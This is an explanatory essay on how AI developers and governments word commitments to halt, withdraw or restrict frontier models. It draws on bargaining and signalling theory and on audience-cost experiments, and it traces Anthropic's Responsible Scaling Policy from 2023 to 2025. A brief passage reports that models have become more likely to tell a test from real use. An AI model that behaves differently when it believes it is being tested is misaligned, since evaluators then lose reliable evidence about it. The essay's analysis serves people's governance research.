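# How developers and governments say when they would halt, withdraw or restrict a frontier AI system

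## What a public stopping condition contains and why it might be believed

A stopping condition is a public statement by an AI developer or government that it will halt, withdraw or restrict an AI system under specified circumstances. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first corporate policy built on such conditions in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with safety policies for their most capable models by December 2025, eleven of which included some condition for halting work or release (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Governments have begun to act too. On 30 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce lifted restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*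 (2026) treats this as one of a series of reversals.

Most of what developers do about severe risks remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*. Anyone judging whether a company would stop therefore has little to go on except the wording of its statement and some idea of what the company would lose by ignoring it.

### What there is to stop

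A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. To make one, a developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of data, using software to adjust the network's numerical parameters, called weights, and then trains it further for particular kinds of task. The result is a very large file of weights. Anyone who has it can run the model and, with a little more training, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

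A company's staff can use a model internally before anyone outside sees it. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its repositories, according to company figures reported by Fudan University. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), wants the law to require companies to tell the government about severe risks from internal use, since the public may otherwise never hear of them. After a public release, customers usually send requests to a copy of the model that the developer controls and can switch off. Some developers instead publish open weights, which people can download and nobody can recall afterwards.

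Halting means stopping the training or development of a model, temporarily or permanently. Withdrawing means taking back a model already in use, whether inside or outside the company. Restricting means limiting who may use a model, or for what, while development continues. A restriction does not oblige a company to stop training. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic chose restriction on 7 April 2026. The company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, judged the model too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected technology partners.

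A stopping condition may apply to deploying a model, developing it, or both. Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions under which they would not deploy a model, but none under which they would stop developing it.

### The six parts

A complete stopping condition has six parts:

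1. The trigger: the event or finding that brings the stop about.
2. The standard of evidence: how sure someone must be that the trigger has occurred, and on the strength of what tests.
3. The action: what exactly stops, and for whom.
4. The judge: who decides that the evidence meets the standard.
5. The exceptions: circumstances that release the author, often because a rival has gone ahead. Such wording is an escape clause.
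6. The terms of resumption: what must be true before work starts again.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why these details should be spelled out. It discusses threats, but the problem applies to other commitments too. Once the specified event has happened, whoever made the commitment would rather not carry it out, and will look for a reading of the words that excuses them. An audience that can see the loophole beforehand will discount the statement from the start. In Schelling's example, the agency in charge of American aid under the Marshall Plan announced in 1950 that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The announcement carried little weight because the agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything.

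His remedy was to attach the penalty to something visible, such as carrying weapons rather than using them, even if that made the rule somewhat arbitrary. Capability thresholds are the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. They follow the same principle, because a model's performance on an agreed test is much easier to observe than the danger it poses.

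### An example taken apart

The standard form for these statements is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to install them. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and he wrote as an advocate but was candid about its weak points.

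Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail. The trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well, in conversation, that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In footnotes, he describes the person as having a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives anything over 10 percent as an example of a substantial chance. He leaves the threshold for "catastrophically damaging" open, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one point of reference.

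A developer with such a model may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the trigger is near. The stop is a fallback, so a developer whose safeguards are ready on time keeps the commitment without ever pausing.

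The commitment is unusually tidy in setting the terms of resumption along with the action, since the prohibition lasts until the developer can put the safeguards in place. It leaves open who certifies those safeguards. Separately from the commitment, Karnofsky suggests that a team of testers, perhaps from another organisation, try to extract the dangerous advice and sign off only if they fail.

Evidence is harder to produce. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, or have a human expert play the part of the model over a chat channel to find out which steps novices get stuck on. When Karnofsky wrote, most developers were using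 a test that is much simpler to run, asking the model questions in biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is easier than helping a novice build a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably not dangerous in this way. If a model does well, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

The commitment's wording does not say what happens when tests are inconclusive. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A standard that required proof of danger would have allowed the companies to release the models without those safeguards. Tests can also underestimate or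 overestimate what a model can do. A model may reveal an ability only when someone prompts it more skilfully, or may appear to have an ability because it memorised similar problems. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

The commitment does not specify who will judge whether its terms are met. Karnofsky observes that two of the company policies at the time involved the board of directors or the wider staff and stated an intention to commission outside audits. He thought long-run success would depend on qualified auditors and regulation. The commitment also has no exceptions, but elsewhere in the paper he proposes that a developer might stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building a more capable model. He also quotes stricter wording from METR, which would require the developer first to exhaust other ways of reducing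 the risk, and then to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Under both versions, the developer decides whether the exception applies.

### Predictions, warnings, promises and threats

Sentences of the form "if this happens, we will stop" can serve different purposes. Some are predictions, which commit nobody to stopping. For example, an executive might say that a shortage of electricity will probably interrupt training next year.

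In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) separates warnings from threats by whether the speaker would want to do what he says when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because to get the trespasser to leave he commits himself to an act he would much rather avoid. A government that tells a developer to add safeguards or lose the right to sell its model is making a threat if the ban would hurt the government too, for example because its own agencies depend on the model.

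Like a threat, a promise commits the speaker to something unwelcome, but it is meant to benefit the person who hears it. Schelling found the two hard to distinguish and suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. By that definition, most corporate stopping conditions are weak promises, because the public, which is supposed to benefit, can neither enforce nor waive them, and the company can usually change them on its own.

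A threat that works does not have to be carried out, because the other side gives way, which is why deterrence relies on threats. Promises lack this advantage. A developer's promise to halt takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability, and making the promise credible does not prevent the model from reaching it. When that happens, the developer has to halt and accept the losses.

Threats and promises can also depend on each other. Schelling points out that threatening spies with relentless pursuit will not bring them out of hiding unless the authorities also promise immunity to those who come forward. Similarly, a government that bars a model until its developer adds safeguards will get them only if the developer believes the bar will then be lifted. The government can make that promise by setting clear terms for resumption.

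### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. Cheap talk can still be believable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that wants to give Sally a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she is not, but only Sally knows whether she is able. If she is, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other; if not, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. If a less able Sally also got 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and the firm would learn nothing by asking.

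A developer that means to stop and one that does not often have reason to publish the same stopping condition, because both want recruits, customers and legislators to believe they would stop. To tell them apart, the audience needs a costly signal, meaning a statement or act whose consequences would deter someone who did not mean it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can send a costly signal. It can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs, by spending money at the outset, as when it mobilises troops. Governments usually tie their hands through audience costs, the penalties imposed by those who heard a commitment and saw it broken. In Fearon's earlier model, from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), leaders face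 a larger penalty for backing down the longer a public confrontation lasts. In the 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case, and experimenters have since tried to measure how much audiences punish broken commitments. Slantchev has argued that mobilising an army ties hands as well as sinking costs, so a single act can send both kinds of signal.

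*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI. It adopted the fourfold scheme in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which added two types to Fearon's pair and found in experiments that each of the four can improve credibility when the costs are high. CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models, while investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, as with continuing verification of AI systems. Reducible costs come first, but the sender can earn them back, as with investment in interpretable models. CSET cautions that companies may see these costs differently from governments. It is also difficult to call a published commitment a costly signal, because publishing it imposes no cost and it ties the company's hands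 only if somebody will notice a breach and act on it.

Sunk costs also have a weakness, which Patell and Guest (2026) show with a small model in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an overwhelming lead in AI to destroy them. In the model, a restrained state would gain nothing from destroying its rivals, while an aggressive one would gain V. If breaking the commitment carries a penalty m, the aggressive state gets V − m by breaking it and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the commitment only if m is at least V. Money already spent does not affect that comparison, so an aggressive state would be willing to spend it to appear restrained, then wait for a chance to break the commitment.

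Patell and Guest also identify two ways a commitment can weaken over time. The gain from breaking it may grow until it far exceeds a penalty that once looked large, and the people who meant it may change their minds or leave. Companies face both problems on a smaller scale. The growing gain is revenue rather than military dominance, and the new leader is a chief executive rather than a president.

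### A test with invented numbers

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a company. Let B be the company's own benefit from stopping, such as an accident avoided; C the cost of stopping, mainly lost sales and lost ground to rivals; and R the penalty for breaking its word, whether in resignations, lost customers or fines. If the company stops, it ends up with B − C. If it carries on, it ends up with −R. It stops when B − C is at least −R, which is to say when

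B + R ≥ C.

If B = 4, R = 8 and C = 10 (all numbers in this example are invented), then B + R is 12, which is more than C, so the company stops. Without the penalty, R, it would not stop, because 4 is less than 10. Any R of 6 or more is enough. Schelling likewise argues that if a finite penalty is below the critical size, a commitment would only impose a loss on the person making it.

Suppose the company has also spent 5 on a safety laboratory. Stopping now leaves it with 4 − 10 − 5 = −11, and carrying on leaves it with −8 − 5 = −13. The difference is still 2, so the laboratory has not changed the decision, though outsiders may have learned something from it about how large B is. If a rival's progress raises C to 13, the company carries on despite its promise. If B were 10, the company would stop even without a penalty for carrying on. Its statement would then be a warning in Schelling's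 sense, which outsiders could believe as readily as the firm believes an honest Sally.

Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. Schelling wrote that enforcement requires both an authority able to punish and the ability to tell whether punishment is due. If a breach has only an even chance of being established, the expected penalty drops from 8 to 4, the left side comes to 8, and the company carries on. The company would stop only if that chance were at least three in four. A vague standard of evidence lowers the chance, and so does a judge paid by the company.

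A company can also avoid stopping, with a smaller penalty than for breaking its word, by openly rewriting its policy before the trigger occurs. Critics will complain, and some employees may leave, but nobody can point to a broken promise, so R falls to, say, 3. Then B + R is 7, which is less than 10, and the company does not stop. Legislation can increase the penalty for breaking a policy. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. But all twelve policies in METR's survey allow for revision. R should therefore be the smaller of the penalty for breaking the policy and the penalty for changing it first.

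## Why conditions are worded vaguely and how readers take them

A developer that worries about being penalized for breaking a promise can word its policy loosely from the start, which is easier than rewriting it later. For example, a hypothetical company might announce, "If our models come to pose an unacceptable risk, we will pause." Nobody outside the company could say how much risk is unacceptable, whether the pause would cover training or only release, or who would decide. To accuse the company of breaking its word, a critic would first have to win an argument about what "unacceptable" means. Even so, readers often take such a statement to promise more than it does.

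### Uncertainty, freedom and the price of backing down

Some vagueness reflects real uncertainty. A company that writes a condition this year is writing about models that do not exist yet, and it may not know which of their abilities will matter or which tests will still be informative. Precise conditions can also lead to both false alarms and missed dangers. For example, a threshold tied to a fixed set of biology questions would catch a model that had merely memorised the answers and miss one that was dangerous in a way the questions did not cover.

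Vague wording also leaves the speaker free to decide later. Political leaders mostly choose ambiguity when they make threats. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed international crises since 1945. They also drew on an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who had found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually left open when, where and how they would respond, and often what exactly would provoke them. They warned of "grave consequences" far more often than they specified military action. Leaders have a reason to be clear, because threats give them leverage, but they also use threats to find out how much risk the other side will run, and they do not want to commit themselves before they know.

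When leaders did issue an unambiguous ultimatum, they had almost always already decided to fight. Similarly, a precise stopping condition may come from a developer that would want to stop anyway, which makes it a warning in Schelling's sense. It may also come from a developer that doesn't expect to reach the threshold for years and so gives up little by being exact.

Snyder and Borghard list the excuses that an ambiguous threat gives a leader who wants to avoid the penalty for backing down. The leader can say that the opponent's action was not of the kind the threat covered (the missiles are not offensive ones), that a mild measure such as an Olympic boycott carried out the threat, or that the real response will come later through a larger defence budget. A developer could easily adapt all of these. It could argue that its model helps novices with biology but not with weapons, that limiting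 the model to vetted customers counted as the pause, or that the next model will have the missing safeguards.

Audiences discount a commitment when they can see the loophole, so a company that wants credit for caution without the obligation benefits most from a loophole that only lawyers notice.

A company may word its conditions vaguely because it does not yet know enough to be precise, or because it wants flexibility. One way for outsiders to tell which is to see whether it promises to become precise, for instance by publishing a numerical threshold before it trains its next model. Such a promise is much easier to make for a company that already meant to be precise once it could than for one that wanted flexibility.

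### A lab and a regulator with different aims

A speaker who knows the exact truth may still have to be vague, because nobody would believe an exact statement. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, where the receiver's decision affects them both. They showed that the sender's message reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori, in a 2021 corrigendum, found incorrect statements in one proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

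In a simple version, a lab is the sender and a regulator is the receiver. The danger of the lab's new model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the lab knows the number. The regulator sets a level of restriction, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to equal the danger. The lab wants the restriction to be 0.1 lower than the danger. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the restriction the regulator sets and the one that side wants.

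If the regulator believed whatever figure the lab gave, a lab whose model had a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5 to get the restriction it wanted. But the regulator knows about the lab's bias, so it would add 0.1 to every report. The lab would then report 0.4, so the regulator could not rely on exact figures even after correcting for the bias.

Suppose instead that the lab uses a cruder code, reporting "low" if the danger is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. The regulator then knows only which range the danger falls in, so its best choice is the midpoint of that range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". The lab wants a restriction 0.1 below the danger. At exactly 0.7 it wants 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the two reports. A lab at 0.65 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it honestly reports "low". A lab at 0.75 wants 0.65, which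 is closer to 0.85, so it honestly reports "high". Since no lab gains by lying, the regulator can believe the report.

The cut falls at 0.7 because of the size of the bias. If c is the cut and b is the bias, the lab at the cut must want a restriction halfway between the two on offer:

c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ + 2b.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the boundary c is 0.7. By the same calculation, each range must be shorter than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Two ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this. Three would need lengths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and the last is impossible, so the regulator can believe two messages at most. Three would fit if the bias were 0.05. At 0.25 or more, no message from the lab could inform the regulator.

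The code is crude, but it helps both sides. Without any report, the regulator would set the restriction at 0.5 and its average loss would be about 0.083. With two messages, that loss falls to about 0.031, and the lab's average loss falls by the same amount.

A lab that dislikes restriction has a reason to report "low" danger, and the regulator has to allow for this, so "low" covers more than twice as wide a range of danger as "high". The regulator learns more when such a lab reports "high", because the range is narrower and the report goes against the lab's own interest.

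This argument rests on the strong assumptions that the lab knows the danger exactly, the regulator knows the lab's bias exactly, they deal with each other only once, lying carries no penalty, and the regulator cannot commit in advance to a fixed response. A company that expects to face the same officials for years has a reputation to lose, which may make more precise statements believable. Nothing guarantees that the two sides settle on the informative code, because there is always another stable outcome in which the lab says anything it likes and the regulator ignores it.

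### Claims that a regulator can check

The result changes when statements can be verified. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If they stay silent, others can infer what they are withholding.

Suppose the lab can either share genuine test results or withhold them, and the regulator at first assumes that a silent lab's model is of average danger and restricts it at 0.5. Every lab whose model is below 0.5 would rather share its results. The models of the labs that stay silent are then more dangerous than average, so the regulator restricts them more. That gives the safest of the remaining labs a reason to share their results too, and the process continues until the regulator assumes that a silent lab's model is as dangerous as possible.

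The argument holds only if the regulator knows the lab has results to show. Otherwise, a lab may be silent because its tests were inconclusive or because it never ran them, and the regulator can't distinguish it from a lab withholding alarming results. A rule that requires every developer to run a given test removes this ambiguity.

A sender may be able to lie freely, be unable to lie, or be able to lie but face consequences for it. California's Senate Bill 53 puts some statements by AI companies in the third category by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Such a law has little effect on vague conditions, because a statement like "we considered the risk acceptable" is hard to prove false. False statements are easier to expose when the trigger is tied to a test that outsiders can repeat.

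### What readers add to "if"

In *On Invited Inferences* (1971), the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most people who hear it conclude that the speaker won't pay if the lawn isn't mowed. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, since the speaker could give the five dollars for some other reason without having lied. Geis and Zwicky called the conclusion an invited inference, and the habit of hearing "if" as "if and only if" is now called conditional perfection.

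Readers can draw the same inference from stopping conditions. If a company says "If a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, we will pause," a reader may conclude that it will pause only in that case, and that everything below the threshold is acceptable. A customer who reads it that way will feel misled if the company pauses for another reason, such as a model that deceives its testers. When the company pauses, the same reader will assume that the model can help build a weapon, although the company may have stopped because its tests broke down.

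The opposite inference is valid. If the company always pauses when a model has the ability, and it has not paused, then the model does not have the ability. But anyone reassured by this is relying on the company's honesty and on its tests, which may miss the ability even if the company is honest.

A speaker can withdraw an invited inference without self-contradiction. The parent can add "and I may give it to you anyway", and a company can add that it may also pause for reasons it has not listed. This makes the policy more accurate without weakening the original commitment, but few readers will notice it in a footnote. Governments that set red lines for one another have a further reason to discourage the inference, because a rival that knows exactly which actions will be penalized can work out which ones will not.

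### How likely is "likely"?

Many conditions contain probability words, and people disagree widely about what such words mean. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled in 1964 that his office had once called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

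The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The answers differed from the official meanings even among volunteers who could look up the definitions. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the term in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

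Vague wording matters particularly in triggers. Karnofsky's sample commitment depends on a "substantial chance" that a novice succeeds in making a weapon, and specifies only in a footnote that a chance above 10 percent might be enough. A reader who missed the footnote could easily assume the threshold was closer to 50 percent, as could an employee applying the policy two years later under pressure to release. If tests then suggested a 20 percent chance, the company might continue in good faith while its critics, also in good faith, accused it of breaking its promise. Readers of Anthropic's policy later disagreed about what the company had promised.

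### Experiments on broken threats and promises

Vague wording protects a speaker only if audiences would otherwise punish a broken commitment. Fearon assumes this in his theory of audience costs, but it is hard to test in real crises. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) explains that leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid making empty threats, so the cases that would bring the most punishment seldom occur. Political scientists have therefore turned to surveys that describe a crisis and randomly vary what the president does.

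*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to send troops but never did. The outcome for the invaded country was the same, but approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat, and the drop grew with the level of escalation. Asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents said that the president had said one thing and done another.

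A stopping condition is usually a promise to hold back, but Tomz had tested only a threat to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues added the case of a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Between June and August 2014, they recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of six versions of the story. Some of the people who read that the president changed course also read that new information had come in and that military experts agreed with the change.

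| What the president said and did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Said the US would stay out, stayed out | 51% | – |
| Threatened force, stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, sent troops | 53% | – |
| Said the US would stay out, sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Abandoning a threat lowered approval by 22 points compared with staying out as promised, while abandoning a promise to stay out lowered it by 12 points compared with carrying out a threat. Each group had about 370 people, so the estimates are imprecise (the second drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 19 points), but the difference between the two drops was statistically significant.

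Citing new information helped a president most after dropping a threat. It raised approval by 36 points, to 14 points above that of a president who had promised to stay out and did. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, it added only 10 points, but that brought approval almost back to the level of a president who carried out a threat. In a follow-up survey that tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, each reduced the loss of approval, the intelligence slightly more.

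Levy and colleagues suggest one reason for the milder response to the broken promise. The threat applied only if an attack continued, while the promise to stay out had no stated conditions. Respondents may have assumed the promise meant "at this time" and so seen little inconsistency when the president changed course. The researchers left this explanation for another study to test. If they are right, the public would see a developer's statement that "we will not release models of this kind" as a weaker commitment than "we will halt if a model passes this test", even though the first sounds more absolute.

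The penalty for breaking a promise to hold back may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports that researchers repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but respondents were no less supportive of a leader who joined a war after promising to stay out. Opinion about war may have changed in the seven years between the experiments, or the first result may have been due to chance.

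Studies of how people react to empty threats usually compare a president who makes a threat and drops it with one who stays out from the beginning. This comparison does not separate two objections to the first president, who has been inconsistent but has also threatened war, which some people dislike whether or not troops follow. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) ran an experiment to separate them and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. The mix of objections also varied considerably with the leader's constituency. A company could face a similar split between people who resent a broken promise to pause and people who resented the talk of pausing in the first place.

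The basic effect has nonetheless held up outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, a replication of four well-known international relations studies, repeated the audience-cost experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States in early 2023. A leader who backed down lost support in all seven countries, though the average effect was about half as large as in the original study.

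### The evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in past crises and found hardly any. The clearest evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. They found no clear case of this, even though they chose crises where the theory should do well. They considered Suez in 1956 the plainest ultimatum, yet they count it among the cases in which a democratic leader backed down and the public did not punish the leader for it.

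Where the public did seem to hold a leader to a threat, it had often wanted a hard line beforehand. In 1898, Britain confronted France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British public was already furious about the French advance, and cabinet hardliners were already pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, when he published his diplomatic correspondence. Observers thought that publishing it had made it hard for him to back down, but a retreat would have been unpopular whether or not he had made a threat.

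Snyder and Borghard also doubt that survey results apply to ordinary politics, because a survey draws respondents' attention to the broken threat and news coverage may not. Later work by Kertzer, Brutger and others gives this objection some support. They reran several survey experiments with varying amounts of background detail and found that more detail weakened the effects. Presenting the situation as hypothetical made no substantive difference.

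The two bodies of evidence are compatible. People dislike inconsistency when somebody points it out and they have little else to judge a leader by. In a real crisis they usually have much more to consider, and whether they wanted the war tends to matter more to them than whether the leader promised it.

### From presidents to companies

Part of this should carry over to AI companies. According to Duck of Minerva's critique of the experiments, respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in any domain, which suggests that they are not thinking specifically about their country's reputation abroad. If the reaction is that general, people can react the same way to a company that breaks its word.

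However, a president faces punishment from voters, while a company faces it from employees, customers, investors and legislators, who want different things. If these audiences care mainly about substance, an investor who always wanted the model on sale will not sell shares over the company's failure to pause, but an employee who joined because of the promise might well resign. The size of R, the penalty for breaking a commitment, then depends heavily on whose support the company needs most.

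In *The Cost of Doing Politics*, Sumner found that boycotts of companies that give money to politicians hurt those companies mainly by damaging their reputations, rather than by reducing sales. Boycotts can discourage companies from donating, but can also push them to seek influence in ways the public cannot see. Punishing companies for breaking their stopping conditions might similarly lead them to stop publishing such conditions.

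Officials appear to read signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon presented the same crisis scenario to members of the Israeli parliament and to ordinary citizens. Both groups judged a state more resolute when it tied its hands (made backing down harder) or sank costs (spent resources up front). The politicians' judgements differed considerably, following their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. Regulators may be similarly divided, with sceptics and supporters of industry drawing opposite conclusions from the same paragraph of a safety policy.

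Wayne and colleagues, including Kertzer, reported in *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025) that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new signals. If the same is true of a board of regulators, the impression a company makes with its first policy may outlast several revisions.

The results on new information are harder to apply to AI companies. Levy and colleagues told their survey respondents that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed. An AI company's new information would usually be its own test results, interpreted by its own staff, and the public might be more suspicious of that. If the public were no more suspicious, a company could get out of almost any commitment to pause, since further tests always produce something new.

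Readers may also suspect that a company's warning about its own model is advertising. A stopping condition implies that the company expects to build something powerful enough to need stopping, which may appeal to investors even as it worries regulators. In the model of the lab and the regulator, such a motive reverses the lab's bias. If the lab wants the regulator to act as though the danger were 0.1 greater than it is, the cut between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the regulator responds to "high" with a restriction of 0.65 instead of 0.85.

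If the regulator cannot tell whether a lab tends to play danger down or play it up, and thinks the two kinds equally common, there is a stable outcome in which the first kind reports "high" when the danger is above 0.6 and the second when it is above 0.4. The regulator responds to "high" with 0.74 and to "low" with 0.26. It takes warnings less seriously than a regulator that knows the lab is trying to avoid restriction. It also takes reassurance more seriously, because some of the labs reporting "low" are ones that tend to play danger up.

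## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. It began as a promise to pause if safety work fell behind. By the ninth version, Anthropic promised to delay only in a few specified situations and otherwise to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic never had to choose between keeping and breaking the original promise for any model, so the dispute is mostly about the promise's wording and how people interpreted it.

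### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) organised version 1.0 around AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the precautions they required. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided.

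Anthropic wrote in bold on the second page that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. People later argued about this sentence. Anthropic's announcement used slightly softer wording, saying that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, contains nearly the same phrase.

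Version 1.0 covered most of the six parts of a stopping condition in some detail. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have taken without improved methods) and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a fourfold increase between tests could not take a model past that point. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security measures were not ready, the company would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found the test too cautious and wrote a better one, or once it had defined the next safety level and put the security measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether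 to delete them. Anthropic also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The weakest part of the pledge was that it relied on Anthropic's own judgment. The company ran and interpreted the tests, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company had set up, though Anthropic said it expected most amendments to be incremental.

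Anthropic allowed a narrow exception. It could imagine loosening its rules if "a clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. The company would act only in consultation with governments and would publish its reasons as far as possible. The exception did not cover ordinary competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would leave other companies' language models out of the baseline when it measured risk, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable and start a race to the bottom.

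### How the exception widened

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) raised the pledge's standard of evidence but weakened the pledge in another way. Anthropic would now have to make a positive case that a model was well below each capability threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. If its safeguards were not ready, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely.

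Footnote 18, attached to a paragraph about how Anthropic could change the policy, weakened the pledge. It covered the case where a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The earlier exception had been for a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, and had required Anthropic to consult governments. The new one extended to any developer with worse safeguards, and replaced the consultation requirement with the promise to lobby.

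Few people would have learned this from the summary at the front, which still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, opened with the same description.

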